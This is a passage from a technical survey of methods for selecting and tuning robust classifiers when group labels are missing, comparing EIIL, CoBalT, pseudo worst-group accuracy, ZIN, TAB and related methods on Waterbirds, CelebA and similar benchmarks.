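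AFR lost 8 points on Waterbirds and almost 10 on CelebA when inferred environments replaced group labels. The figures with group labels come from earlier work, so differences in the search may explain part of the loss. Even so, the near tie for EVaLS doesn't show that worst-environment accuracy can replace group labels for other methods.

The comparison also omits worst-class accuracy, a simpler criterion. Ye and colleagues used it with the same validation set and reached about 92% on Waterbirds, so a developer may not need environments for that dataset.

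### Splitting the data with a random linear layer

Ghaznavi and colleagues tried two simpler ways to divide the selection part. The first separates the images that the ERM network classifies correctly from those it gets wrong. The second does the same after replacing the network's last layer with a random, untrained one. All examples in a class have the same label, so with two classes the random layer splits each class in two along a random direction in the network's features.

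| Way of dividing the data | Waterbirds | CelebA | UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|---|
| EIIL | 88.4% | 85.3% | 82.1% |
| ERM network's mistakes | 82.1% | 48.4% | 79.2% |
| Random linear layer | 88.7% | 78.1% | 82.4% |

The random layer matched EIIL on Waterbirds and UrbanCars. It was 7 points worse on CelebA, with a standard deviation of 5 points. Ghaznavi and colleagues expected a random cut to partly separate the groups because images from the same group have similar features. How well it separates them depends on the draw, and a developer without group labels can't tell which draws are good.

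Splitting each class in half at random would have been a useful control. Both halves would then have the same mix of groups, apart from chance, and the criterion would reduce to a noisy version of worst-class accuracy. Without that control, the experiment doesn't show how much of the random layer's success came from the network's features and how much from dividing the data by class.

Selecting models by their accuracy on the ERM network's mistakes worked badly on CelebA, where the selected models had an average accuracy of only 69.5%. Ghaznavi and colleagues point out that mistakes can also come from wrong labels or damaged images, and a criterion based on them favors models that fit those errors. Scoring models by their minimum accuracy across groups makes this worse, because if the best achievable accuracy on the mistakes is 60%, a model can drop to 60% on all the easy images without lowering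 its score. EIIL's environments were more mixed, and the many ordinary images in each probably protected it from this problem.

### Groups built from visual concepts

CoBalT, a method by Arefin and colleagues, forms groups without using a classifier's mistakes. It first trains a network, without class labels, to divide each image into regions, such as parts of a bird or the water behind it. It then matches each region to the nearest entry in a learned list of concepts, so one image can have several concepts, and images from different classes can share a concept.

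CoBalT then trains a classifier on images sampled by concept. For each image in a batch, it picks a concept at random, then picks a class within that concept with probability proportional to $(1/n_{c,y})^{\lambda}$, where $n_{c,y}$ is the number of images of class $y$ with concept $c$. If one concept matched the water backgrounds of Waterbirds exactly, it would cover 1,057 waterbirds and 184 landbirds. With $\lambda=2$, the value Arefin and colleagues used on this dataset, 97% of the images drawn from that concept would be landbirds.

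For selection, each pair of class and concept is a proxy group, and the checkpoint to keep is the one whose lowest group accuracy is highest. Arefin and colleagues compared this criterion with selection by human group labels and by average accuracy. The Colored MNIST they used has five classes, and 99.5% of its training images are aligned.

| Stopping criterion | Waterbirds | CelebA | Colored MNIST |
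|---|---|---|---|
| Human group labels | 90.6% | 88.0% | 79.0% |
| Class and concept groups | 89.0% | 89.2% | 73.5% |
| Average accuracy | 90.6% | 81.1% | 74.5% |

On CelebA, selecting models with the concept groups worked as well as with human labels and 8 points better than with average accuracy. The concept groups had no advantage over average accuracy on the other two datasets, whose validation sets do not share the training bias. On ImageNet-9, whose test photographs have altered backgrounds, results from the two methods were within 0.2 points of each other.

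The CelebA gain is somewhat surprising because the method assumes that concepts occupy separate regions of the image, and gender has no separate region. Arefin and colleagues expected less benefit on CelebA for this reason. Part of the gain may come from dividing the data by class, since selecting models by worst-class accuracy alone also worked far better than selecting by average accuracy on CelebA in Yang and colleagues' benchmark.

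The number of concepts is another setting to choose. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 74.4% with four concepts, 88.3% with eight, 86.7% with twelve and 88.3% with sixteen. Discovering that four is too few requires group labels. Using more concepts also produces more groups with fewer examples in each, which makes the lowest group accuracy noisier.

Clustering the features of an ERM network is an older approach. GEORGE trains GroupDRO on the clusters and keeps the checkpoint with the highest worst-cluster validation accuracy. Garg and colleagues list GEORGE's worst-group accuracy as 76.2% on Waterbirds and 53.7% on CelebA, compared with 63.3% and 40.3% for ERM. These figures reflect both training and checkpoint selection, so either could explain the weak CelebA result.

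Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) clusters heatmaps that mark which parts of each image influenced the model's prediction, and a person then labels whole clusters. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* tested it on validation sets of 200 images, with only two images in the smallest groups. SpRAy performed poorly with severe imbalance and with complex features. Gender was hard because a network can infer it from many cues, such as a beard, make-up or chin shape, so the heatmaps do not form clear clusters.

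### Latent groups and a rule for stopping

In *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, Garg and colleagues build the proxy groups into the classifier. As the previous section described, they train briefly and then split each class into an easy and a hard branch. They can repeat the split to arrange the network's outputs in a tree with up to three levels, which have one, two and four outputs per class, respectively.

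They call their criterion, the lowest accuracy over the predicted branches, pseudo worst-group accuracy (pWGA). Even for a three-level tree, it uses the branches of the second level, because the third-level groups may be too small to measure reliably. The score determines which checkpoint to keep within each level after the first, and also whether to keep a deeper tree. Let $p^{*}$ be the highest pWGA so far and $n$ the number of validation images in the worst group. Garg and colleagues keep a new level only if it scores at most 1.96 standard errors below $p^{*}$:

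$$\text{pWGA}_{\text{new}}\;\ge\;p^{*}-1.96\sqrt{\frac{p^{*}(1-p^{*})}{n}}$$

Otherwise they stop adding levels and return to the tree with the highest score. If the best score is 80% and the worst group has 100 images, a deeper tree can score as low as 72.2% and still be accepted, or 64.3% if the group has only 25 images. The rule allows larger drops when the groups are small, so it favors the deeper tree when the evidence is weakest.

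The next table compares the rule with fixing the depth in advance. The figures are worst-group test accuracies averaged over five seeds. UMNIST is the digit dataset with few eights.

| Dataset | Always two levels | Always three levels | Chosen by the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 87.8% | 86.8% | 88.0% |
| CelebA | 86.1% | 82.0% | 86.1% |
| UMNIST | 94.4% | 93.0% | 93.7% |
| Colored MNIST | 72.3% | 71.9% | 72.9% |

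The rule avoided most of the loss from a third level on CelebA. However, a fixed two-level tree did about as well on every dataset, with results within 0.7 points of the rule's.

Choosing a checkpoint within a level depends more on how well pWGA ranks models. Its rank correlation with true worst-group accuracy during training, given in the previous section, ranged from 0.43 on UMNIST to 0.92 on CelebA. But pWGA can rank models well and still underestimate their worst-group accuracy. For two-level trees, average pWGA was 70.2% on CelebA and 78.1% on UMNIST, about 16 points below the true test figure on both. A developer can use it to compare checkpoints but not to judge whether a model is good enough to deploy.

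pWGA also has weaknesses for comparing hyperparameter settings. Every candidate defines its own groups through its predictions, so two candidates may be scored on different divisions of the same images. EVaLS avoids this by fixing the environments before retraining. A second problem is that the accuracy of a predicted branch is its precision, and in Yang and colleagues' benchmark, worst-class precision tended to fall as worst-group accuracy rose. If the same holds for branches, pWGA could rank a more robust setting below a less robust one, even though it orders the checkpoints within a run well.

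### What the criteria cost and assume

| Source of the proxy groups | Extra work | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| EIIL environments | One search over the assignments | The reference model relies on the bias |
| Random linear layer | Almost none | The network's features separate the groups |
| CoBalT concepts | Training a second network to find concepts | The spurious feature has its own region in the image |
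| Easy and hard branches | A short first stage of training | The network learns the bias before the intended feature |

Training the candidates takes most of the computing time. Garg and colleagues timed complete runs on CelebA using one H100 GPU. Their method took 42 minutes, EIIL followed by GroupDRO took 48, and GEORGE took 337. They searched 50 to 100 settings per dataset, which would take 35 to 70 hours on CelebA if every trial took 42 minutes. CoBalT needs 20 epochs to learn the CelebA concepts and another 60 to train the classifier.

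Ghaznavi and colleagues retrain only the last layer for each setting, on at most 1,200 CelebA images, so they can compare more than a hundred settings with little compute. EVaLS uses up held-out data rather than compute, because retraining and selection both need conflicting examples. It also assumes that the ERM network has already learned the intended feature in its frozen layers, since retraining the last layer can give that feature more weight but can't create it.

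EVaLS also needs held-out data because, as Kumar found, a converged network's loss no longer separates aligned from conflicting training examples. A developer with no data to spare therefore can't run step 3 on the training set of a converged network. Kumar's sensitivity test, described in the previous section, runs each training example through the network only twice. It assumes that the network has fitted the conflicting examples individually, which makes its predictions on them fragile.

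Like the helper models in the previous section, EIIL and the easy and hard branches go wrong if the network has already learned the intended feature. CoBalT doesn't have this problem, but it treats every concept as a possible bias, including parts of the bird. If one concept corresponds to a pelican's bill, the only landbirds assigned to it may be a few badly matched images, and the lowest group accuracy could then depend on those images.

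## What selection without group labels cannot detect

A developer without group labels can calculate selection criteria only from labelled examples and model predictions. If two situations produce exactly the same examples but differ in which feature is spurious, any such criterion selects the same model in both, and that model is the wrong choice in one of them.

### Two worlds with the same data

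In *ZIN*, Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) built such a case from coloured digits with two classes, two shapes and two colours. Half of the images come from each of two sources. The table shows how often each feature agrees with the label.

| Feature | First source | Second source | Mixed data |
|---|---|---|---|
| World 1: shape (intended) | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| World 1: colour (spurious) | 80% | 90% | 85% |
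| World 2: shape (spurious) | 80% | 70% | 75% |
| World 2: colour (intended) | 85% | 85% | 85% |

A developer who doesn't know the sources sees only the mixture, which is the same in both worlds. Colour and shape both agree with the label in 63.75% of images, only colour agrees in 21.25%, only shape in 11.25%, and neither in 3.75%.

Suppose the developer has to choose between a classifier that uses only shape and one that uses only colour. The last two criteria in the next table use a helper model to divide the images into those it classifies correctly and those it misclassifies.

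| Criterion | Shape classifier | Colour classifier | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 75% | 85% | Colour |
| Lowest group accuracy, helper uses colour | 75% | 0% | Shape |
| Lowest group accuracy, helper uses shape | 0% | 85% | Colour |

Each criterion makes the same choice in both worlds. In Lin and colleagues' test data, the spurious feature agrees with the label in only 10% of images. The shape classifier would therefore get 75% right in World 1 and 10% in World 2, while the colour classifier would get 10% right in World 1 and 85% in World 2. A larger validation set would only give more precise estimates of the same validation proportions.

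Lin and colleagues trained several methods on both datasets and measured their test accuracy.

| Method | Knows the sources | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Learning from Failure | No | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

All three methods that were not given the sources failed in one of the worlds. XRM had the same problem when Pezeshki and colleagues swapped the roles of shape and colour.

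### The theorem and its conditions

Lin and colleagues define the invariant features as the direct causes of the label. They proved that, for any mixture of sources their model of the data can generate, a different set of invariant features, including at least one that is really spurious, could have generated the same mixture. The developer therefore needs an assumption or information beyond the labelled data to tell invariant features from spurious ones. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) points out that unlabelled inputs don't distinguish them either.

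The further information in ZIN is a variable $Z$ recorded with each example, such as the time or place of a photograph. The method learns a function $\rho(Z)$ that divides the data into environments. Let $X_v$ be the invariant features and $X_s^k$ any one of the spurious features, and let $H(Y\mid\cdot)$ be the uncertainty that remains about the label. Lin and colleagues require that

$$H(Y\mid X_v,\rho(Z))=H(Y\mid X_v)\quad\text{for every }\rho$$

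$$H(Y\mid X_s^k)-H(Y\mid X_s^k,\rho(Z))\ge C>0\quad\text{for some }\rho$$

The first condition is that the environment gives no further information about the label once the invariant features are known. The second is that each spurious feature's relationship with the label changes across at least one division of the data. With some technical assumptions, ZIN finds the invariant features if both conditions hold, and it can fail if either is violated.

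EIIL violates the first condition because it can use an example's label to assign that example to any environment. If it puts every image whose shape disagrees with the label in one environment, shape looks unreliable even when it is the intended feature.

Real metadata helped to varying degrees. Lin and colleagues trained models to recognise smiles on CelebA, with gender as the spurious feature. ERM's worst test accuracy was 47.6%. ZIN matched this when $Z$ was one other attribute, such as age or glasses, and reached 63.5% with four attributes and 67.3% with seven. Invariant risk minimisation with gender labels reached 75.0%. When classifying land cover from satellite data, ZIN was 66.1% accurate on new locations with latitude and longitude as $Z$. It was 62.5% accurate with climate variables, which break the first condition because they carry information about land cover itself. EIIL reached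 64.8% without using $Z$, so its assumption apparently held there.

Some selection criteria can favour a biased model even when the environments are correct. In World 1, as in the ColorMNIST experiment described earlier, colour predicts better than shape in both sources, so selection by worst-environment accuracy picks colour. Only colour's accuracy changes between sources, which is evidence that colour is the spurious feature. The environments must differ enough to provide such evidence. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) finds that recovering the invariant features is otherwise statistically impossible.

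Ghaznavi and colleagues argue that EVaLS, which selects models by their accuracy on inferred environments, is consistent with Lin and colleagues' result. They start from a trained model and try to make it robust to its own reliance on shortcuts, without claiming to identify spurious features from data alone. This narrower claim still assumes that the feature the model relies on is a shortcut. In World 2, an ordinary network correctly relies on colour, so reducing that reliance would make it worse.

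### When the intended feature is easier to learn

Methods that use a helper or reference model usually need the bias to be easier to learn than the intended feature. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) finds that a network's reliance on a feature depends on both how available the feature is and how well it predicts the label. Changing the extent, colour and spatial frequency of image backgrounds changed how readily networks used them as shortcuts. None of these properties depends on whether the feature is spurious, so a large, brightly coloured object could be easier to learn than its background.

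A simulation by Lin and colleagues shows the effect on EIIL. The spurious feature agrees with the label 99.9% of the time in the first half of a period and less often in the second half, while the intended feature agrees with it at a constant rate. The last two columns give the lowest accuracy over four test environments.

| Spurious feature, second half | Intended feature | ERM | EIIL |
|---|---|---|---|
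| 90% | 80% | 7.6% | 59.4% |
| 70% | 90% | 57.3% | 16.8% |

In the first row, the spurious feature is the better predictor overall, at about 95%, so the reference model relies on it and EIIL helps. In the second row, the spurious feature averages about 85%, and the intended feature is the better predictor. Lin and colleagues suggest that EIIL's reference model may then learn both features.

### When conflicting examples are common

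If 40% of the training images conflict with the bias, a network that follows the bias gets only 60% right, so training strongly favours learning something else. A network that does so is a poor helper. In World 2, a milder case, the spurious feature is shape. Shape disagrees with the label in 25% of images and colour disagrees in only 15%, so ERM learns colour.

This failure often matters less for model selection than it seems, because average accuracy works better when conflicting examples are common. If 40% of examples were conflicting, model A from the earlier example would average 63.4% and the less biased model B 89.2%. The risk is that a developer who expects conflicting examples to be rare will use a proxy criterion anyway.

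The expectation can also be wrong for only one class. In CelebA's validation set, 51% of the non-blond people are women. A method that treated the smaller group in each class as bias-conflicting would mislabel non-blond men, who are aligned with the bias.

### When labels are wrong

When an example that follows the bias is mislabelled, it looks like one that conflicts with the bias. Suppose annotators had mislabelled a random 10% of the Waterbirds training images. About 350 landbirds on land would then carry the label "waterbird", along with about 50 of the 56 real waterbirds on land. A helper model that used only the background would misclassify all 400, so seven-eighths of this proxy group would be mislabelled.

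Selecting by the lowest group accuracy could then rank a random classifier above model B. On validation data with the same errors, B would match the label on 85% of the real waterbirds in this group but only 8% of the mislabelled landbirds, because it classifies most of those as landbirds. Its accuracy on the group would be about 18%, while random guessing would score about 50% on every group. The mean over groups would be safer, because it would also count B's accuracy on the groups with mostly correct labels.

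In *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026) flipped different shares of the training labels and measured worst-group accuracy. KNN-RAD first corrects labels by comparing each example with similar ones. The paper's own method, POTER, gives more weight to training examples that resemble validation examples from the rare groups.

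| Method on Waterbirds | No flipped labels | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GroupDRO | 90.6% | 72.9% | 54.3% | 52.2% |
| AFR | 88.3% | 58.7% | 61.2% | 52.9% |
| KNN-RAD | 91.0% | 82.4% | 74.7% | 68.9% |
| POTER | 90.9% | 89.4% | 87.9% | 85.3% |

GroupDRO lost almost 40 points even though it had the group labels. High loss no longer identified the examples that needed attention. AFR also relies on high loss and failed for the same reason. On CelebA with 30% of labels flipped, GroupDRO fell to 54.8% and POTER to 78.2%.

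Errors concentrated in the rare groups hurt KNN-RAD more. As the share of wrong labels in those groups rose from 10% to 60%, its accuracy on Waterbirds dropped from 88.1% to 7.5%, while POTER still reached 78.3% at the highest noise level. Jo and colleagues assume a validation set with correct class and group labels, so their experiments don't show how badly label noise would affect a developer who has neither.

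*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* compared model selection using validation groups from true labels of the spurious feature with selection using groups from inaccurate SpRAy clusters. With true labels, the highest-scoring model also did well on test data. With the inaccurate clusters, the highest-scoring model generalised poorly, and selection missed another top candidate that would have done about as well as the best model chosen with true labels.

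### More than one bias

A developer may know about one bias and miss another. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) introduced the UrbanCars dataset to study this problem. In its training pictures of urban and country cars, the background and a second object, such as a fireplug or a cow, each match the type of car 95% of the time, independently of each other.

| Background | Second object | Share of training pictures |
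|---|---|---|
| Matches | Matches | 90.25% |
| Conflicts | Matches | 4.75% |
| Matches | Conflicts | 4.75% |
| Conflicts | Conflicts | 0.25% |

Suppose a developer has background labels and a validation set with these proportions. A model that used only the object would be right in 95% of pictures in every background group, so its worst-group accuracy would also be 95%, but it would misclassify every picture in which the object conflicts with the car type. The developer would see the problem on the official UrbanCars validation set, which is balanced like that of Waterbirds, because the model would score 50% in each background group.

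Li and colleagues found that reducing a model's reliance on one bias often increased its reliance on the other. This happened even though they chose the stopping epoch by worst-group validation accuracy, which requires group labels. Methods that infer groups had the same problem, and *MiMu* (2025) suggests one reason. Its models relied strongly on backgrounds and only weakly on watermarks, so the mistakes of a helper model trained on such data would mostly reveal the background.

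Ghaznavi and colleagues tested selection with one known and one unknown bias. Their dataset, Dominoes-CMF, places a photograph above a red or green image of a digit or an item of clothing. The label depends on the photograph, and both the colour and the type of the lower image are spurious. The type of lower image was the known bias, with a correlation of 75%, and colour was the unknown bias, whose strength they varied.

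When DFR used groups defined by the known bias alone, with a colour correlation of 95%, its worst-group accuracy over both biases was 34.55% lower than that of a version with labels for both. EVaLS did better when selecting by inferred environments than by labels of the known bias. Incomplete labels can therefore be worse for selection than no labels. The likely reason is that the original network relied on both biases, so environments inferred from its predictions reflected both. The evidence is limited to one synthetic dataset and one small network.

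A bias can also go unnoticed in a widely used dataset. Li and colleagues found that many ImageNet training pictures of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters. Adding a similar watermark to all the validation images lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%. None of the original validation pictures of cartons has the watermark, and the network classified only 48% of them correctly. A developer who checked the accuracy of each class could have noticed this low score, but it would not have revealed the cause.

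### Combinations that the validation set lacks

Proxy groups can give more weight to rare examples, but not to absent ones. Tsirigotis and colleagues created sMPI3D to test the second case. It contains photographs of a robotic arm holding a coloured object, and the task is to name the object's shape. In the training and validation sets, each shape appears in only some of the six colours, while the test set includes every combination of shape and colour equally often.

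| Method | 2 colours per shape | 3 colours | 4 colours | 5 colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of test combinations seen in training | 33.3% | 50.0% | 66.7% | 83.3% |
| ERM | 31.9% | 47.7% | 71.9% | 83.1% |
| GroupDRO | 31.2% | 46.0% | 69.7% | 82.2% |
| JTT | 31.9% | 48.9% | 67.8% | 83.3% |
| uLA | 59.6% | 80.5% | 91.1% | 98.1% |

ERM, GroupDRO and JTT have accuracies close to the share of combinations they saw in training, as would happen if they classified seen combinations correctly and nearly all unseen ones incorrectly. Group labels gave GroupDRO no advantage. Suppose one model gets all of the seen combinations right and none of the unseen ones, while another gets 98% of the seen and 60% of the unseen ones right. If the validation set contains only seen combinations and the second model's errors are spread evenly across it, the first model scores higher however the validation images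 are grouped.

uLA, which validates candidates against a biased linear classifier, did much better. With two colours per shape, it must have classified at least 39% of the unseen combinations correctly. But Tsirigotis and colleagues attribute the gain to self-supervised pretraining. Their ablation also showed that the helper had not recovered the colour bias well, so the result says little in favour of the selection criterion.

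When many features vary, a validation set is likely to lack some combinations of feature values and class. Ten binary features and two classes give 2,048 combinations, and a few thousand examples will probably not cover them all.

### Groups that barely affect the predictions

Inferred environments are useful only if they contain different mixes of groups. Ghaznavi and colleagues measured how much a minority group's share of its class differed between two inferred environments. The difference averaged 28.7 percentage points on datasets with spurious correlations, but was only 0.8 points in the minority class of CivilComments, and 1.1 and 1.9 points in two classes of MultiNLI.

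With such similar environments, worst-environment accuracy is little more than a noisy version of worst-class accuracy. Ghaznavi and colleagues explain that the features defining the groups in these two datasets don't predict the label well, so they are barely represented in the last layers of the network, which EIIL relies on to detect them. They therefore restrict EVaLS to spurious correlations. A developer who doesn't know the bias can't check whether a dataset meets this restriction, because doing so requires group labels.

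The training half of EVaLS still worked on these datasets. With group labels used for selection, it reached a worst-group accuracy of 68.0% on CivilComments, compared with 61.2% for ERM, and 75.1% on MultiNLI, compared with 64.8%. XRM's groups also gave good results with GroupDRO on both datasets, so the failure of EIIL's environments does not extend to every kind of proxy group.

### How far the evidence reaches into language models

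Most of the experiments on selection without group labels use image classifiers. The text experiments mainly use BERT, which is tiny by current standards, to classify comments or sentence pairs.

*Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) covers parts of the problem for language models. It compares supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce good answers, with DPO and KTO, which train on preference data. Each method was used to fine-tune Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters on nine datasets, with an artificial bias in either 10% or 90% of the training data, for a total of 162 final models.

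Greater exposure to the bias often reduced accuracy, but in some arithmetic tasks accuracy stayed level or rose. DPO and KTO did better than supervised fine-tuning on arithmetic. On questions about a document, where an irrelevant word or date marked the correct answers in training, supervised fine-tuning was about 40% to 48% accurate, against 30% to 34% for DPO and KTO. Shuieh and colleagues compared training methods, not selection criteria, but their design also shows how hard selection could be. The irrelevant word or date appeared only in preferred answers, so a validation set from the same source would contain no conflicting pairs, much as the sMPI3D validation set contains no unseen combinations.

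*From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares accuracy on generated answers, validation loss, agreement between checkpoints, and keeping the last checkpoint as selection criteria. But it addresses the problem of having too little validation data, not misleading data. Measuring agreement requires prompts but no correct answers, so it is attractive to a developer with few labels. However, if most checkpoints in a run relied on the same shortcut, selecting by agreement would probably favour checkpoints that use it.

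In preference training, the bias might be people's preference for longer answers. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, build on a proof that a model trained with DPO can rely on spurious features such as length even with unlimited data, because the reliance comes from the data distribution. They counter this reliance by adding ties, which are pairs of equally good answers that differ only in the spurious features. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to recommend hotels and, separately, to prefer safe answers when emojis were the spurious feature, then tested it on data with the correlations reversed. In the hotel task, accuracy was 74.6% with 500 randomly chosen ties and 92.1% with 500 chosen by how strongly the original model preferred one answer to the other. In the emoji task, the same change raised it from 59.3% to 68.4%.

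These experiments selected training examples, not checkpoints, but one of their measurements could serve as a selection criterion. For a held-out set of $N$ ties, let $m_n$ be the difference between the rewards that the model implicitly assigns to the two answers in tie $n$. Moya and colleagues measure reliance on the spurious features by

$$E_{\text{cf}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}m_n^2$$

A model that ignored the spurious features would score zero, but so would the starting model before any DPO training, because DPO measures rewards relative to it. A developer would therefore have to combine this score with a measure of accuracy. Constructing the ties also requires changing the spurious features without changing the quality of the answer, which a developer can't do for an unknown bias.

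## Tuning less, or labelling a few examples

Developers who can't trust their validation score can instead use a training method with fewer settings to tune, so that less depends on the score, or pay annotators for a small number of group labels.

### TAB step by step

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues designed TAB (Targeted Augmentations for Bias mitigation) to leave nothing to tune beyond the settings of ordinary training. It relies on the loss histories described in the section on when to stop training, and has four steps:

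1. Train a helper network in the ordinary way and record the loss on every training example at every epoch.
2. Within each class, use k-means to split the examples into two clusters by loss history.
3. Draw examples at random from the smaller cluster, with repeats, and add these copies to the training set until the two clusters are the same size.
4. Train a new network from scratch on the enlarged set.

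The k-means algorithm starts with two centres and assigns each example to the nearer one. It then moves each centre to the mean of its examples and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. The invented aligned and conflicting histories in the earlier section are 2.1 apart, and almost all of that distance comes from epochs 2 and 3. Later epochs barely change it because both losses are near zero, so the clusters depend little on when the helper stops training.

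JTT requires the developer to choose how many times to repeat each misclassified example, whereas TAB calculates the number of repeats from the cluster sizes. If the 3,682 landbirds in Waterbirds split into clusters of 3,482 and 200, TAB adds 3,282 copies of images from the smaller cluster, so each of those images appears about 17 times on average.

The smaller clusters contained 41% of the conflicting training images in both Waterbirds and CelebA. In CelebA, only blond men counted as conflicting, and upsampling raised their share of the training set from 0.8% to 9.4%. For Waterbirds, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues report that conflicting images make up 66% of the enlarged set. That can't be right, because the smaller clusters and their copies fill exactly half of the set and the conflicting images in the larger clusters could add only about 3 percentage points, for a maximum of about 53%.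 The 66% may be the share within the smaller clusters alone.

### What TAB gains

The table gives worst-group accuracy, or worst-class accuracy for BAR. GroupDRO had group labels for both training and tuning.

| Dataset | ERM | TAB | GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even-Odd | 56.0% | 81.9% | 57.7% |
| Colored MNIST | 47.0% | 63.3% | 59.3% |
| Waterbirds | 44.9% | 55.9% | 68.5% |
| CelebA | 34.8% | 40.0% | 85.7% |
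| BAR | 29.6% | 38.9% | – |

TAB beat ERM on all five datasets, but on CelebA it closed only about a tenth of the gap to GroupDRO. Learning from Failure did better there even when averaged over all the settings in its grid (45.6%). A method without settings protects the developer from choosing a bad one, but it can still do worse than the average setting of a method that needs tuning.

The way TAB handles classes may explain part of the CelebA result. It balances the two clusters within each class but leaves the classes at their original sizes, so blond people remain a small minority. In Yang and colleagues' benchmark, balancing the classes alone raised ERM's worst-group accuracy on CelebA by more than 16 points.

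TAB does little harm when there is no bias to correct. On CUB, a set of photographs of 200 bird species with no known spurious correlation, its average accuracy was 73.0%, compared with 74.8% for ERM and 69.9% for JTT. TAB also takes less computation than tuning JTT. On Colored MNIST, the full search for JTT took 14.8 times as long as one TAB run, though a TAB run took up to 2.5 times as long as ERM.

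### The settings TAB inherits

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call TAB hyperparameter-free, meaning that it adds no settings to those of ordinary training. It still needs a learning rate and a weight decay, and they used the values that gave ERM the highest average validation accuracy. These values may not suit the final network, because training that gives some examples extra weight can need a much stronger $\ell_2$ penalty, as GroupDRO did on CelebA.

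Early stopping for the final network also uses the biased validation set. Training ends unless average validation accuracy rises by more than 0.1 percentage points within five epochs. If 5% of the validation images are conflicting and accuracy on the rest stays level, accuracy on the conflicting images has to rise by more than 2 points in that time. For blond men, who make up 0.9% of the CelebA validation set, accuracy has to rise by about 11 points. The rule can therefore stop a network that is still improving on the rare group, and the dip in validation accuracy that the same paper describes makes this more likely.

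TAB's Price of Unawareness is exactly 1 on every dataset only because its grid has a single entry. A more informative test would run TAB with several learning rates and weight decays and report how much worst-group accuracy varies.

Adding options to a method brings back the tuning problem. When Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues randomly rotated, shifted and blurred the copied digits, worst-group accuracy on Colored MNIST rose by up to 17 points at a correlation of 99%, but the same changes could lower it at 98%. A developer who doesn't know how strong the bias is therefore can't tell whether these changes will help.

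### Newer methods without group labels

Papers from 2025 and 2026 report much higher scores without group labels, although most of their methods have more settings than TAB. GERNE, the method of Asaad and colleagues, computes the gradient on two batches, one of which contains a larger share of conflicting examples. It then moves further in the direction of that batch:

$$g=g_{\text{less biased}}+\beta\,(g_{\text{less biased}}-g_{\text{biased}})$$

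If conflicting examples make up 5% of one batch and 20% of the other, setting $\beta=2$ in GERNE has the same average effect as training on a batch with $20+2\times(20-5)=50\%$ conflicting examples. Without group labels, GERNE splits each class into two proxy groups, the examples on which an ERM model has the highest loss and the rest, and forms the batches from these groups. The developer has to choose $\beta$, how much the batches differ, and how large the high-loss group is.

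Asaad and colleagues tuned these settings by worst-group accuracy on labelled validation data and, in a separate test, by worst-class accuracy.

| Method and selection | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GERNE, by worst group | 90.2% | 86.3% | 71.0% |
| GERNE, by worst class | 89.9% | 74.2% | 63.1% |
| ERM, by worst class | 69.1% | 57.6% | 63.2% |

Without the validation labels, GERNE scored 12 points lower on CelebA and 8 points lower on CivilComments, where its advantage over ERM disappeared. On CelebA, it did no better than class balancing (sampling both classes equally often), which reached 74.1%. Asaad and colleagues point out that the loss on Waterbirds was small because the official validation set is balanced.

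Jo and colleagues ran their reweighting method POTER on Waterbirds without group labels and selected models by average validation accuracy. POTER reached a worst-group accuracy of 89.3%, compared with 90.9% with the labels. They used the whole validation set as the reference for setting the training weights, so the balance of that set helped with both training and selection.

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (Fazla and Hashemi, 2026) describes a method related to TAB that discards data instead of copying it. The method first trains a biased network, giving every example a weight of $e^{-\ell/m}$ after each epoch, where $\ell$ is the example's loss and $m$ is the median loss. An example at the median gets a weight of 0.37, and one with five times the median loss gets 0.007, so the network learns mostly from examples that fit the bias. A second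 network then learns what the biased one does not capture.

They cluster the examples by their loss histories in the biased network and draw at random from the high-loss cluster. If this doesn't fill the quota, they add examples from the other cluster, chosen to cover a range of difficulty for the second network. An ordinary ERM model trained on the selected 10% of the data reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.9% on Waterbirds, compared with 81.2% for class-balanced ERM on all the data. The corresponding figures were 79.4% and 73.2% on MetaShift, and 84.3% and 66.0% on a version of UrbanCars.

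On Waterbirds, a random 10% of the images gave 62.2%, and a group-balanced 10% chosen with group labels gave 92.7%. The selection therefore worked almost as well as one based on group labels. But the 10% quota happens to suit this dataset. It amounts to about 480 images, twice the 240 conflicting ones, so a selection that found all the conflicting images would be evenly balanced. In a dataset with a different share of conflicting examples, the same quota would give a different mix.

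Fazla and Hashemi list their method as using no group labels in training or validation. They also list uLA as using validation group labels, although Tsirigotis and colleagues selected its models with proxy groups, so such lists need checking. Fazla and Hashemi's method has several settings, including the length of each stage and the quota, and any setting tuned on the official Waterbirds validation set would benefit from that set's balance.

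The methods can't be ranked from these results, because their ERM baselines on Waterbirds range from 44.9% to 81.2%. TAB's test was harder because its developers weighted the validation images to match the training proportions. No result here shows that a method with few settings and no group labels comes close to GroupDRO on CelebA.

### How many labels a rare group needs

As Liu and colleagues acknowledge, developers must suspect what the bias is before they can label examples by group. Those who do can then ask how many to label.

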